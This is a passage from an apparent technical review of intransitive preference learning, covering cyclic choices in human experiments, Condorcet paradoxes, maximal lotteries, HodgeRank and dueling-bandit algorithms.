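A simple calculation shows how the better model depends on the amount of data. Suppose that n players without any features play N matches, spread evenly over all pairs, and that we fit q by least squares without a penalty. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so the variance of a result is close to 1 if the players are well matched. A utility model has to estimate n − 1 numbers and a free table of q has to estimate n(n − 1)/2. Noise then adds about (n − 1)/N to the mean squared error of the utility model and n(n − 1)/(2N) to that of the table. The utility model has a further error C, the mean square of the part of q that no ratings can explain, and more data do not reduce it. The table is therefore better once

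N > (n − 1)(n − 2)/(2C).

When C = 0.04, the cyclic part typically changes a win probability by 10 percentage points. With 30 players, the table then needs about 10,000 matches, or 23 per pair, to predict better than the utility model. If the cyclic part is twice as large, about 2,500 matches are enough. K_I needs fewer matches when the features are informative, because it can use results from similar pairs, but the same trade-off applies.

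A study of simulated choices fits this pattern, although it did not include K_I. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (Cao, Nock and Davis, 2026) tested four general-purpose models on five rules for choosing between two options. One rule, the lexicographic semiorder, can produce cycles. A person who follows it compares the options on the most important attribute and moves to the next one only if the difference is too small to notice. With 10 to 100 training choices, a generalised additive model fitted this rule best. This model adds up a separate curve for each attribute, so it is a utility model. With 300 choices, a neural network that need not follow a utility function was best. Cycles are again rare, since only about 2% of triples of random options form one at the threshold the study used.

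Another dataset contained real choices between energy policies from 822 people, with ten choices per person for training and six for testing. A linear utility model and the neural network most often predicted five or six of the six test choices correctly, while a Gaussian process most often predicted four or five. With so few choices per person, even the simplest utility model was hard to beat.

Hu and colleagues ran the largest tests of the intransitive kernel. On 60,000 battles between Pokémon, K_I had an AUC of 0.86 and K_T 0.82, with almost no variation between runs. A Pokémon's advantage is known to depend on its opponent, because the game gives some types an edge over others, such as water over fire. Even so, a single utility function accounts for most of what can be predicted. On 95,359 tennis matches, K_I had an AUC of 0.58 and K_T 0.52, but only the model with K_I knew the surface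 and whether the match was indoors, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to that information and how much to the kernel.

Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, compared the Bradley–Terry model with a method that estimates a skew-symmetric table of q without using features. To avoid overfitting, the method limits the sum of the table's singular values, which favours tables that a few patterns can explain. On matches between 1,958 professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II, it correctly predicted 76.6% of held-out results, compared with 71.3% for Bradley–Terry. Fewer than 2% of the possible pairs of players had played each other in the training data. Lee and Chen attribute the gain to the design of the game, in which players choose between units that are strong against some units and weak against others.

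"Intransitive preference kernels" reports that 70% of all triples of players in the fitted table violate strong stochastic transitivity. A cycle violates this condition, but so does a triple with a clear ranking if the best player's advantage over the worst is smaller than the best's over the middle player or the middle player's over the worst, so fewer than 70% of triples may be cycles. In a table of independent random numbers, 75% of triples would violate the condition, and only a third of these would be cycles. The higher accuracy on held-out matches is better evidence against the Bradley–Terry model than this count.

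Some of the StarCraft II gain may come from changes in players' strengths over time, which neither model takes into account. If A beats B one year, B beats C the next and C beats A the year after, the pooled results form a cycle even if the players had a clear ranking every year. Lee and Chen say that future models should account for these changes.

The Bradley–Terry model did slightly better on men's professional tennis from 2000 to 2018, with 65.8% against 65.2%, even though Pahikkala and colleagues had used tennis as the example when they introduced their kernel. Lee and Chen suggest that professionals have to be good at everything because opponents quickly exploit a weakness, and that cycles may be more common among weaker players, whose skills are less balanced.

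## Are cycles in human judgements real preferences or errors?

StarCraft II has cycles because its designers built them in. A person choosing between gambles or job applicants has no such rules to follow, so a cycle in the answers may come from a mistake, from a change of mind or from what the person really prefers. The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles on purpose, using these five gambles:

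| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The students saw each prize as a number, but the chance of winning it only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the one with the larger prize. The difference in chance between a and e is easy to see, so he expected the same students to choose e over a.

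This rule is called the lexicographic semiorder, and it produced cycles in the simulated choices of Cao and colleagues. Tversky illustrates it with an employer who cares most about intelligence but treats a one-point gap as measurement error and then decides by experience. If applicants A, B and C score (2,6), (3,4) and (4,2) on intelligence and experience, A beats B and B beats C on experience, but C beats A on intelligence because they differ by two points.

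Tversky invited 18 Harvard students to a preliminary session and kept the eight whose answers showed the expected pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, yet chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the predicted direction, and Tversky counted five of the violations as statistically significant. One student described the rule almost exactly, but when asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

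In a second experiment, 15 students chosen from 36 compared college applicants described by three scores. About 31% of the triples were cycles, compared with the 20% that Tversky expected from random variation under weak stochastic transitivity.

He also proposed a more general rule, the additive difference model, in which a person compares two items one attribute at a time and adds up the advantages:

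q(x,y) = Σᵢ φᵢ(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)).

Here uᵢ(x) is the value of attribute i of item x, and φᵢ is an increasing function with φᵢ(−d) = −φᵢ(d), so q is skew-symmetric. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, the preferences are transitive only if every φᵢ is linear, which makes q a difference of utilities. If people give large differences more or less than their proportional weight, some of their preferences must form a cycle.

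Such cycles can be hard to find. Suppose φᵢ(d) = d + bᵢd³. Around a loop of three items, the linear terms cancel and the cubic terms add up to 3bᵢ times the product of the three differences, so halving all the differences divides the total by eight. Tversky therefore thought that experimenters were unlikely to detect consistent cycles unless they used a theory to choose which items to compare.

### Majorities can cycle when no voter does

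Tversky said that a student preferred x to y if the student chose x more than half the time. This amounts to a majority vote among the student's 20 answers, and the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that majority votes can form a cycle even if every voter has a consistent ranking. Take three voters with these rankings, from best to worst:

- Voter 1: x, y, z
- Voter 2: y, z, x
- Voter 3: z, x, y

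Voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x, so each of these preferences has a two-to-one majority.

To find how often this happens by chance, suppose each voter independently has one of the six possible rankings, all equally likely. This gives 6³ = 216 equally likely combinations. A cycle in this direction needs at least two votes for each of the statements "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x", six in all. No ranking agrees with all three statements, so three voters can give six votes only if each agrees with exactly two. Each statement then gets exactly two votes, so each voter must reject a different one. Only the three rankings above do this, and the voters can hold them in 3! = 6 ways. The opposite cycle can occur in six more ways, so the probability of a cycle is 12/216 = 1/18, or about 5.6%.

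With more voters, the probability rises towards 8.8%, and the majority margins for the three pairs become approximately Gaussian, with correlation −1/3 around the loop. K_I gives the same correlation, and hence the same chance of a cycle, for three items whose similarity is 0.5.

A cycle in pooled answers is therefore not evidence that any one person has cyclic preferences. If we train K_I on the pooled answers of Condorcet's voters, it will learn the majority cycle, but a utility model that is also given the voter's identity as context can learn all three rankings.

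This distinction weakens one of Chau and colleagues' reasons for expecting cycles to be common. They cite a study of methods for ranking search results, which found that usually no method beat every other more than half the time. These comparisons pool many queries, so the totals may form a cycle even if the methods have a consistent order on each query.

### Can one person's changing rankings explain the cycles?

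*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) applies Condorcet's example to a single person. A student offers his advisor two of three meeting places at a time. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. She always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday, so she has a ranking every day but it changes from day to day.

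Regenwetter and colleagues call this a mixture model. The person has some probability of being in each of several states, and every state has its own ranking. Since no ranking agrees with more than two of "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x", the choice rates must satisfy

P(x,y) + P(y,z) + P(z,x) ≤ 2.

This is a form of the triangle inequality. The advisor's rates add up to exactly 2, so they only just satisfy it. When there are at most five items and the person must always choose, a mixture of rankings can produce the observed rates if and only if every triple satisfies the inequality in both directions.

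The student with the five-gamble cycle above chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%. The sum is 2.15, but with only 20 answers per pair, sampling error alone could easily explain the excess over 2. Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one inequality, but only one did so significantly, and another was right at the 5% threshold. Tversky had also used the wrong reference distribution for his own test. When Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985, only one violation of weak stochastic transitivity remained significant.

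Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students, without selecting those who seemed likely to cycle. They used Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, a second set of cash gambles with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as movie rentals and coffees. In 23 of the 54 resulting datasets, the rates satisfied every inequality. Only two datasets broke them significantly, both from the same student.

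In simulations, their test detected violations 77% of the time on average. They drew the simulated choice rates at random from everywhere outside the region the inequalities allow, and none of the resulting datasets fell inside it. Most of these violations were probably larger than those of Tversky's students, so the test may detect mild cycles less often.

Satisfying the inequality does not show that a person's preferences are transitive. Suppose someone always prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, but makes a mistake in a third of all answers. The rate for each pair is two thirds, the same as the advisor's. Breaking the inequality does not show that there is a cycle, either. A person who ranks x, y, z but errs 5% of the time on x against y and on y against z, and 25% of the time on x against z, has rates of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.25 around the loop, which add up to 2.15. *Risky decision making*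 (2016) makes the related criticism that earlier claims to have found cycles did not properly allow for people who change their preferences and also make errors.

### Experiments that still find cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found one set of lotteries that is hard to explain by errors:

- X pays £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise.
- Y pays £10 for certain.
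- Z pays £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise.

One hundred students compared each pair twice, with other tasks in between. The answers formed a cycle for 59% of the students the first time and 60% the second. Most of these students chose X over Z, Z over the certain £10, and the certain £10 over X.

Butler and Pogrebna based their lotteries on the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox, the same kind of cycle as among Herbrich and colleagues' three documents. Here X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z more than X with probability 5/9. Most students cycled in the opposite direction, so the paradox does not explain their choices.

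The experiment included nine other sets designed this way and a control set, in which only 6% of the answers formed cycles. Across the ten designed sets, the figure was 26.5%. Tossing a coin for every answer would produce 25%, so this average is little evidence that the cycles are real preferences. The repeated answers are more informative. In the set above, 26 of the 31 students who gave the same three answers both times repeated a cycle.

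According to *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024), the psychologist Michael Birnbaum has argued that changing preferences combined with errors can account for these choices. For the set above, the errors would have to be extreme. Someone with a fixed ranking x, y, z who always chooses x over y and y over z but tosses a coin between x and z will cycle half the time. If errors are independent and affect at most half of the answers for any pair, no one with transitive preferences can cycle more often than that, even if their ranking changes between questions. If all 100 students cycled half the time, about 25 would cycle on both occasions. In fact 34 did, and chance would produce at least that many only about 3% of the time. The other nine sets had cycles in 18% to 30% of cases, which errors can produce.

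Butler and Pogrebna also asked the students to rank all three lotteries at once. If the students' rankings change but are always transitive, a lottery cannot come first more often than it beats either of the other two. In the set above, X beat Y in 28.5% of choices, Y beat Z in 35.5% and Z beat X in 27%, so these are upper limits on how often X, Y and Z can come first. (Butler and Pogrebna's table of limits assigns these figures to the wrong lotteries.) The limits add up to only 91%, but one of the three lotteries has to come first every time.

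The test relies on people judging two lotteries the same way when a third is present, but they didn't. Students chose Z over the certain £10 in 129 of 200 direct choices, but in 97 of those 129 cases they ranked the £10 higher when X was on the list. The rankings are therefore good evidence that preferences depend on the available options, but weaker evidence for cycles in pairwise preferences.

#### Response times

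Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use the time people take to answer as additional evidence. People tend to be slower and make more errors when they are close to indifferent. In their model, each choice depends on a skew-symmetric strength of preference, like q, plus noise that averages zero. The sign of the total determines the choice, and the larger its size, the faster the answer. They prove that q(x,y) must be at least zero if, for every time limit t,

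P(x,y) F(x,y)(t) ≥ P(y,x) F(y,x)(t),

where F(x,y)(t) is the share of choices of x over y that took at most t seconds. In other words, whatever the time limit, the person must have chosen x within it at least as often as y.

If a cycle arises because a person switches between rankings, at least one pair in it should fail this test. For example, a person might switch equally often between Condorcet's three rankings, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for the best, middle and worst items in each. The person then prefers x to y by 1 in two of the rankings and y to x by 2 in the third. Choices of y are rarer but faster, so y is chosen more often than x within a short enough time limit. The utility differences also average zero.

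Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments with 60 and 30 participants. It could determine every preference in only 21% of the possible loops in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Among the loops with every preference determined, the median participant had cycles in 19.7% and 9.1% respectively. In the most frequent cycles, which resemble Tversky's, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, but chose the first gamble over the last when comparing the two directly.

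They conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain these cycles, but this assumes that speed reflects strength of preference in the same way in every state. A person who is slower in some states than in others could break the rule. The theorem also applies to exact choice rates and response-time distributions, while the second experiment had only 20 answers per pair. One cycle that the paper presents as genuine includes a pair on which the participant chose one gamble 12 times out of 20. A fair coin tossed 20 times would land heads at least 12 times in about a quarter of such experiments.

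#### Practice and the option to decline

Practice appears to make people more consistent. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, asked 308 people in Britain and Germany to choose from each of 15 sets of two to four lotteries five times, without feedback. Participants could put off a choice at a small expected cost. By the last round, 57.5% made choices that fitted a utility function without ties, nearly twice as many as in the first round. About a quarter did so throughout.

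This experiment had no group that was forced to choose, so it does not show how much the option to put off a choice helped. Dohmen and Gerasimou cite three other studies in which people were more consistent when they were free not to choose. Regenwetter and colleagues also recommend letting people say they are indifferent.

### Should a model explain the inconsistency?

Benavoli and Azzimonti think modelling the source of apparent irrationality is more informative and more accurate than learning q directly. They point out that a direct model needs a lot of data to learn transitivity. They distinguish three sources and model each with one or more utility functions.

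The first possible cause of cycles is noise. Suppose the utilities of x, y and z fall in equal steps, and the probability of preferring one item to another is a logistic function of the difference in their utilities. A person who compares each pair once produces a cycle 24% of the time with steps of 0.2, and 3% of the time with steps of 2. If we repeat the questions enough times, the majority answers match the ranking x, y, z.

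A person may also be unable to notice small differences. Suppose three items have utilities 1.4, 0.7 and 0, and the person notices only differences greater than 1. The person reliably picks the first item over the third but has to guess on the other two pairs. Both guesses are wrong a quarter of the time, which completes a cycle. If the person may decline to choose, the guesses disappear and so do the cycles. The threshold here applies to total utility, whereas Tversky's employer has a threshold on one attribute and uses another to break ties, which produces a cycle without guessing.

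When a person has several conflicting utilities, whether their choices form a cycle depends on how they settle the conflict. Suppose a buyer ranks three laptops by speed, weight and battery life, and the three rankings conflict in the same way as those of Condorcet's three voters. If the buyer tosses a coin whenever the criteria disagree, the answers will vary from one time to the next and only sometimes form a cycle. If the buyer follows the majority of the criteria, the same cycle will appear every time. If the buyer is allowed to decline and chooses only when all the criteria agree, as in ChoiceGP, no cycle will appear.

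Chau and colleagues argue instead that the criterion can change with the pair, so no single ranking underlies the choices. In their example, the description of item C contains a cue that matters when the person compares it with A but not with B. Suppose someone looking for a flat usually takes the cheapest, and A is the cheapest and C the most expensive. The advertisements for A and C mention noise, but the one for B does not. The person chooses A over B and B over C on price, but C over A because C is quieter. The person has a clear reason for every choice, so this cycle, which K_I can represent, may well persist even with the option to decline.

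The following table shows how repeating the questions and allowing people to decline could help to tell these explanations apart.

| Explanation | Same questions repeated | Person may decline |
|---|---|---|
| Noise around one ranking | Majority answers approach the ranking | Cycles can remain if the person still answers |
| Differences too small to notice | Answers to close pairs vary | Person declines close pairs and cycles disappear |
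| Conflicting utilities, settled by coin toss | Answers to conflicting pairs vary | Person declines these pairs and cycles disappear |
| Conflicting utilities, settled by majority | Same cycle returns | Person declines conflicting pairs and cycles disappear |
| Ranking changes between occasions | No cycles within an occasion, but possibly in the totals | Same as without the option |
| Criterion changes with the pair | Same cycle returns | Cycle remains |

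The experimenter can detect a changing ranking only by asking about all three pairs before it changes. If the ranking can change after every question, it can produce the same choice rates as a fixed cycle with errors, as in the example of the two-thirds rates. More repetitions don't help in that case, and the experimenter needs other evidence, such as response times or a record of what changed.

A model can predict choices that form a cycle without information about what causes the cycle. In the advisor example, a single utility function can do no better than predict 50% for each pair of meeting places. K_I can learn the correct rate of two thirds, even if the data doesn't include why she changes her mind.

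## How can one choose when no option is best?

Besides predicting comparisons, a utility function u ranks the items. Choosing then means finding the item with the highest u, and a buyer who can't get the best laptop knows which one to try next. A utility function also protects people from a series of trades known as a money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a small fee to swap an item for one they like better. Starting with C, they pay to swap it for B, then B for A, then A for C. They have paid three fees and are back to owning C. This can't happen with a utility function, because every swap raises u.

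A learned q with cycles offers none of this, so we need another rule for choosing. Consider three items with

q(A,B) = 2, q(B,C) = 1, q(C,A) = 1.

With the logistic link, A beats B 88% of the time, while B beats C and C beats A 73% of the time.

### Rules that pick a single item

The obvious choice is a Condorcet winner, an item that beats each of the others. The example has none, and a winner can become less likely as items are added. Under the K_I prior with ten unrelated items, each item has a 1 in 512 chance of beating the other nine. At most one item can do so, so the chance that a Condorcet winner exists is the sum of these ten chances, about 2%. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) reports none in MSLR-WEB10k, a standard collection of web-search data.

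An item's Copeland score is the number of opponents it beats. At least one item always has the highest score, but items can tie, as in the example, where all three score 1.

Both rules use only the sign of q, so a narrow win counts as much as a decisive one. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* considers a Condorcet winner that beats every opponent 51% of the time. Suppose there are ten items, and the runner-up loses narrowly to this winner but beats the other eight 90% of the time. Against a random opponent, the runner-up then wins 85% of the time and the Condorcet winner 51%.

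The Borda score is this average probability of beating a randomly chosen opponent. In the example it is 57% for A, 50% for C and 43% for B. Adding up each item's values of q gives the same order, with 1 for A, 0 for C and −1 for B. But the two versions can disagree because the link flattens large values. An item with q = 6 against one opponent and q = −1.5 against two others has a positive sum but wins only 45% of its matches on average.

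In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) object that adding identical copies of an item can change the Borda or Copeland winner. If the shop stocks three copies of C, the Borda sums become −1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for each C, so B moves from last place to first. With three copies of A and one each of B and C, C wins. Copeland scores give the same winner in both cases.

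The items in a kernel model often fill a region of feature space, so an item's Borda score depends on which opponents we average over. If we average over the laptops in a catalogue, a manufacturer can change the winner by listing more versions of the same machine.

### Choosing at random

There is always a best choice if we may choose at random. Let w(a) be the probability of choosing item a. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities such that

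Σₐ w(a) q(a,b) ≥ 0 for every item b.

No item is better on average than a maximal lottery. In the example, the only maximal lottery chooses A with probability 1/4, B with probability 1/4 and C with probability 1/2. Against A, it scores −2 with probability 1/4 and +1 with probability 1/2, which averages zero. It also averages zero against B and C.

*Back to Blackwell* (2026) traces maximal lotteries to papers by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. Dudík and colleagues call a maximal lottery a von Neumann winner, because its existence follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem. Suppose two players secretly choose items x and y, and the first player receives q(x,y) from the second. By the theorem, there is a value V such that the first player can guarantee an average of at least V and the second can hold the first to an average of at most V. Since q is skew-symmetric, the players are in the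 same position, so the second can also guarantee V. Their payoffs add up to zero, so V must be 0. A lottery that guarantees an average of at least 0 against every item is a maximal lottery.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it. Adding copies of an item doesn't change the other items' probabilities, because the copies only share the original's probability. The argument also works for a continuous q on a closed and bounded region of items. If the base kernel has d features, some maximal lottery uses at most d + 1 items, because the result depends only on the lottery's average feature vector.

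The probabilities can look odd because, in a cycle of three, each item's probability is proportional to the strength of the one comparison that doesn't include it. If q(A,B) rises from 2 to 10, A's probability falls from 25% to 8% and C's rises to 83%. A's bigger win over B makes B a worse choice for an opponent, and C beats A.

Brandl and Brandt argue that lotteries also avoid the money pump, because someone who can choose any lottery would pick the most preferred one and then have no reason to trade. They cite Fishburn's objection that the money pump applies transitive thinking, in the form of money, to intransitive preferences.

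The first reply works only until the draw, because a person who draws A still prefers C and will pay to swap unless they have committed to keeping the result. The reply is more convincing when the options can be divided. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, 100 delegates vote on four proposals for a national budget. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10. The maximal lottery is 1/6 A, 1/6 B and 2/3 C, and the delegates can adopt this mixture as the budget without drawing lots. The resulting budget gives 25% to education, 27% to transportation, 30% to health and 18% to the military. This is the best compromise only if the delegates value mixed budgets as they would value lotteries, which rules out diminishing returns to spending on a department.

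### The closest utility function

We can also replace q with the utility function that fits it best and choose the item with the highest utility. If every pair counts equally, the least-squares utility of an item is its average q against all the items, including itself. This gives 1/3 for A, 0 for C and −1/3 for B. These are the summed scores divided by three, so this method also chooses A.

Subtracting the utility differences from q leaves the cyclic part:

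| Pair | q | Utility difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| B against C | 1 | −1/3 | 4/3 |
| C against A | 1 | −1/3 | 4/3 |

The utilities cancel around the loop, so the cyclic part keeps the whole loop sum of 4 and spreads it evenly over the three pairs. The squares of q add up to 6, with 2/3 coming from the utility part and 16/3 from the cyclic part. The best utility function therefore accounts for only a ninth of this total, and it picks the wrong winner in two of the three pairs.

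*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) applies this calculation to 1,000 triples of summaries written by language models, using preferences predicted by another model. Only 1.4% of the triples were cycles, but the probabilities from the closest utility function still differed from the predicted ones by 3.1 percentage points on average.

The same split works when some pairs have not met. Xiaoye Jiang and colleagues introduced it as HodgeRank in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008). When pairs are missing, the cyclic part consists of cycles of three and a harmonic component, which is made up of longer loops that do not break down into cycles of three. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, but A has never met C and B has never met D, the loop is purely harmonic. A learned q has a value for every pair, so it has no harmonic component.

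HodgeRank can also give more weight to pairs with more comparisons, as in the version that *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes. On cyclic data, these weights affect the ranking. Suppose that B and C have met four times as often as the other two pairs. The weighted fit is then

u(A) − u(B) = 2/9, u(B) − u(C) = 5/9, u(A) − u(C) = 7/9,

so B overtakes C even though no value of q has changed. A model with K_T has the same weakness, because it fits the comparisons people happened to make. If we first learn q with K_I and then average it over all opponents, we can choose the weights ourselves.

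### Why the rules disagree

The table below shows the results for the example. We get the second lottery by replacing q with the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, and the third by replacing q with its sign.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Borda score | 57% | 43% | 50% |
| Least-squares utility | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Maximal lottery from q | 25% | 25% | 50% |
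| Maximal lottery from win probabilities | 27% | 27% | 45% |
| Maximal lottery from signs | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The Borda score favours A and the lottery favours C because the two methods assume different opponents. If A, B and C are tennis players and the opponent will be drawn at random, A is the best player to send. If two captains pick players in secret, always sending A is a mistake, because the other captain will learn to send C. The other captain cannot exploit a captain who picks by the lottery.

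The rules also differ in how they use the size of q. The Copeland score ignores it. Summed scores and the first lottery treat a rise in q from 0 to 1 as equal to a rise from 4 to 5, although the first rise takes the win probability from 50% to 73% and the second only from 98.2% to 99.3%. Treating them as equal makes sense if q measures how much a person cares, as in Fishburn's theory of choice between lotteries, but a captain who only wants to win should use the win probabilities.

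Someone buying a single laptop faces no opponent, so neither argument settles the choice. A has the best average, but a buyer who chooses A will still prefer C.

### Searching for the best item with a utility function

So far we have assumed that q is known. In practice, we often have to decide which comparisons to ask for while looking for a good item.

Preferential Bayesian optimisation looks for the best item using few questions. It fits a Gaussian process to the answers so far and uses an acquisition function to score how useful each possible next question would be. Most of this work assumes a utility function. For example, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020) showed in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* that the Laplace approximation to the utility's posterior is usually very poor under the probit link.

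Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, still assume a utility. Their acquisition function, the knowledge gradient, is the amount by which the highest predicted utility should rise after the next answer. Researchers had thought that this required an approximation, but Wu and Gardner found an exact formula for a Gaussian process with the probit link. If the person prefers x₁ to x₂, the predicted utility of any item x changes by

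c · Cov(u(x), u(x₁) − u(x₂)) / √(Var(u(x₁) − u(x₂)) + 1),

where c is a positive number that is larger for more surprising answers. The method averages over the two possible answers and picks the question with the highest result.

Dueling bandits are a related problem in which poor choices made while learning also count against the learner. In each of T rounds, the learner picks two items and sees which one wins. The regret is the total amount by which the chosen items fall short of the best one. For example, when a search engine tests two rankings on real users, both rankings should be good.

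With a utility function, the shortfall is a difference in u. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, review several methods that place u in the RKHS of a base kernel, which puts q in the RKHS of K_T. The regret of the better methods grows roughly as √T times a factor that depends on the kernel. Ben Yahmed and colleagues allow more general classes of utility functions and conclude that learning from comparisons is as efficient as observing rewards directly. Their algorithm picks the pair with the highest sum of estimated utilities plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference. Without a utility function, there is no such sum to maximise. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) also assumes that differences in a reward function determine the win probabilities.

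### Learning without a utility function

If a Condorcet winner exists, we can look for it without assuming that the other items have a ranking. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) studies how many comparisons this takes when the items have no features. One way is to compare the winner with every other item. If it beats some item only 51% of the time, that item alone takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 comparisons.

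The other way is to show that each remaining item loses to something. If the close rival loses to a third item 80% of the time, about 1/0.3² ≈ 11 comparisons are enough to rule it out once we have found the third item. If only one of 100 items beats the rival that often, finding it takes on the order of 100/0.3² ≈ 1,100 comparisons, still far fewer than 10,000. These figures leave out logarithmic factors. Saad and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better than the best combination of the two approaches. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the second approach has no such advantage, because the best item beats each other item at least as often as any third item does.

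When there may be no Condorcet winner, the learner needs another target. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) uses the Copeland winner and suggests that the lack of a Condorcet winner may be an even greater problem with infinitely many items.

#### Learning the maximal lottery

Dudík and colleagues measure regret by how well the best fixed opponent would have done against the learner's choices. This definition works for any skew-symmetric q. They run two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm against each other. In each round, one copy chooses the first item and the other chooses the second, and the winner receives 1 and the loser −1.

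Suppose each copy finishes at most R points behind the best fixed choice it could have made. One copy's winnings are the other's losses, so they cancel when we add the two guarantees. A fixed opponent can therefore have gained at most 2R in total against both copies' choices, an average of R per copy. Standard bandit algorithms keep R on the order of √T even if the rewards change over time, so the guarantee doesn't require transitivity. In the example, the long-run frequencies of the choices would approach the lottery computed from win probabilities, because the copies' only feedback is wins and losses.

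Their method can also use context, such as a user's search query, by choosing among policies, which are rules that pick an item based on that context. The two-copy algorithm needs time and memory in proportion to the number of policies. Dudík and colleagues give two other algorithms that need much less of both if a classification algorithm can find the best policy for given losses.

#### Learning the Borda winner

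A Borda winner always exists, but learning which item it is can lead to more regret. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits*, proved that the worst-case regret over T rounds grows at least as fast as T^(2/3). For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

The proof uses a set of good items and a set of bad ones. The good items tie with each other and differ only in how often they beat the bad items. The learner therefore has to keep playing bad items to find the best good one, and each such round adds to the regret. After n exploratory rounds, the remaining error is about 1/√n, so the total regret over T rounds is about n + T/√n. This total is smallest when n is on the order of T^(2/3).

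That rate is for the worst case. Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, give an algorithm for items without features whose Borda regret grows only with powers of log T when the win probabilities are fixed and one item has a clear lead. If the probabilities can change from round to round, the T^(2/3) rate applies again. If the Condorcet winner stays the same throughout, they achieve √T regret even when the other probabilities change.

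#### Using item features

In the model of Wu and colleagues, each pair has a feature vector that changes sign when the items are swapped, and the win probability depends on a weighted sum of these features. The features of the intransitive kernel K_I also change sign under a swap, so the theory covers K_I as long as the number of features is finite. The regret bound grows with the number of pair features to the power 2/3, or, for K_I, roughly with the number of features per item to the power 4/3.

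Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *GL-LowPopArt*, come closest to an optimisation method for the intransitive kernel. In their "bilinear dueling bandits", q(x,y) = xᵀΘy for an unknown skew-symmetric matrix Θ, which is the form K_I gives with a linear base kernel. They assume that Θ has low rank, meaning that a few patterns explain all the preferences. The algorithm first compares pairs chosen to reveal as much as possible about Θ. It then picks the item with the highest estimated Borda score and plays it against itself in all remaining rounds. The regret again grows as T^(2/3), but the bound uses the low rank, which a method that treats all pair features as unrelated cannot do.

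There appears to be no Bayesian optimisation method that uses K_I with a nonlinear base kernel, though much of what one would need already exists. Let s(x) be the average of q(x,y) over a chosen distribution of opponents y. If q is a Gaussian process, so is s, because an average of jointly Gaussian values is Gaussian. The formula of Wu and Gardner therefore still holds if we replace u(x) with s(x) and u(x₁) − u(x₂) with q(x₁,x₂). Before any data, the covariance it needs is

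Cov(s(x), q(x₁,x₂)) = k(x,x₁) m(x₂) − k(x,x₂) m(x₁),

where m(z) is the average similarity between z and the opponents. A win for x₁ thus raises the predicted score of similar items, and it does so more when x₂ is a typical opponent than when x₂ is an unusual one.

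## What else have these models been used for?

Besides predicting winners, researchers have used the intransitive kernel to rank a given player's opponents, find groups of items that people can compare with each other, and explain why one item beats another. The same formula appears in quantum physics.

### A separate ranking for each player

Rock, paper and scissors have no overall ranking, but each move has its own ranking of opponents:

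| Player's move | Easiest opponent | Middle | Hardest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | scissors | rock | paper |
| Paper | rock | paper | scissors |
| Scissors | paper | scissors | rock |

A model can rank possible opponents for a given player, starting with the one the player is most likely to beat. Pahikkala and colleagues call this task conditional ranking and suggest using it in online games, where people often want an opponent of similar skill.

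A utility model gives every player the same list, because Q(v,x) depends only on u(v) − u(x). The three lists in the table conflict in the same way as the rankings of Condorcet's three voters, so a single list can put at most 5/9 of the pairs in the right order. K_I allows a different list for each player. The lists can differ even without cycles, as long as the win probabilities violate strong stochastic transitivity. Because the model uses features, it can also rank unseen opponents for an unseen player.

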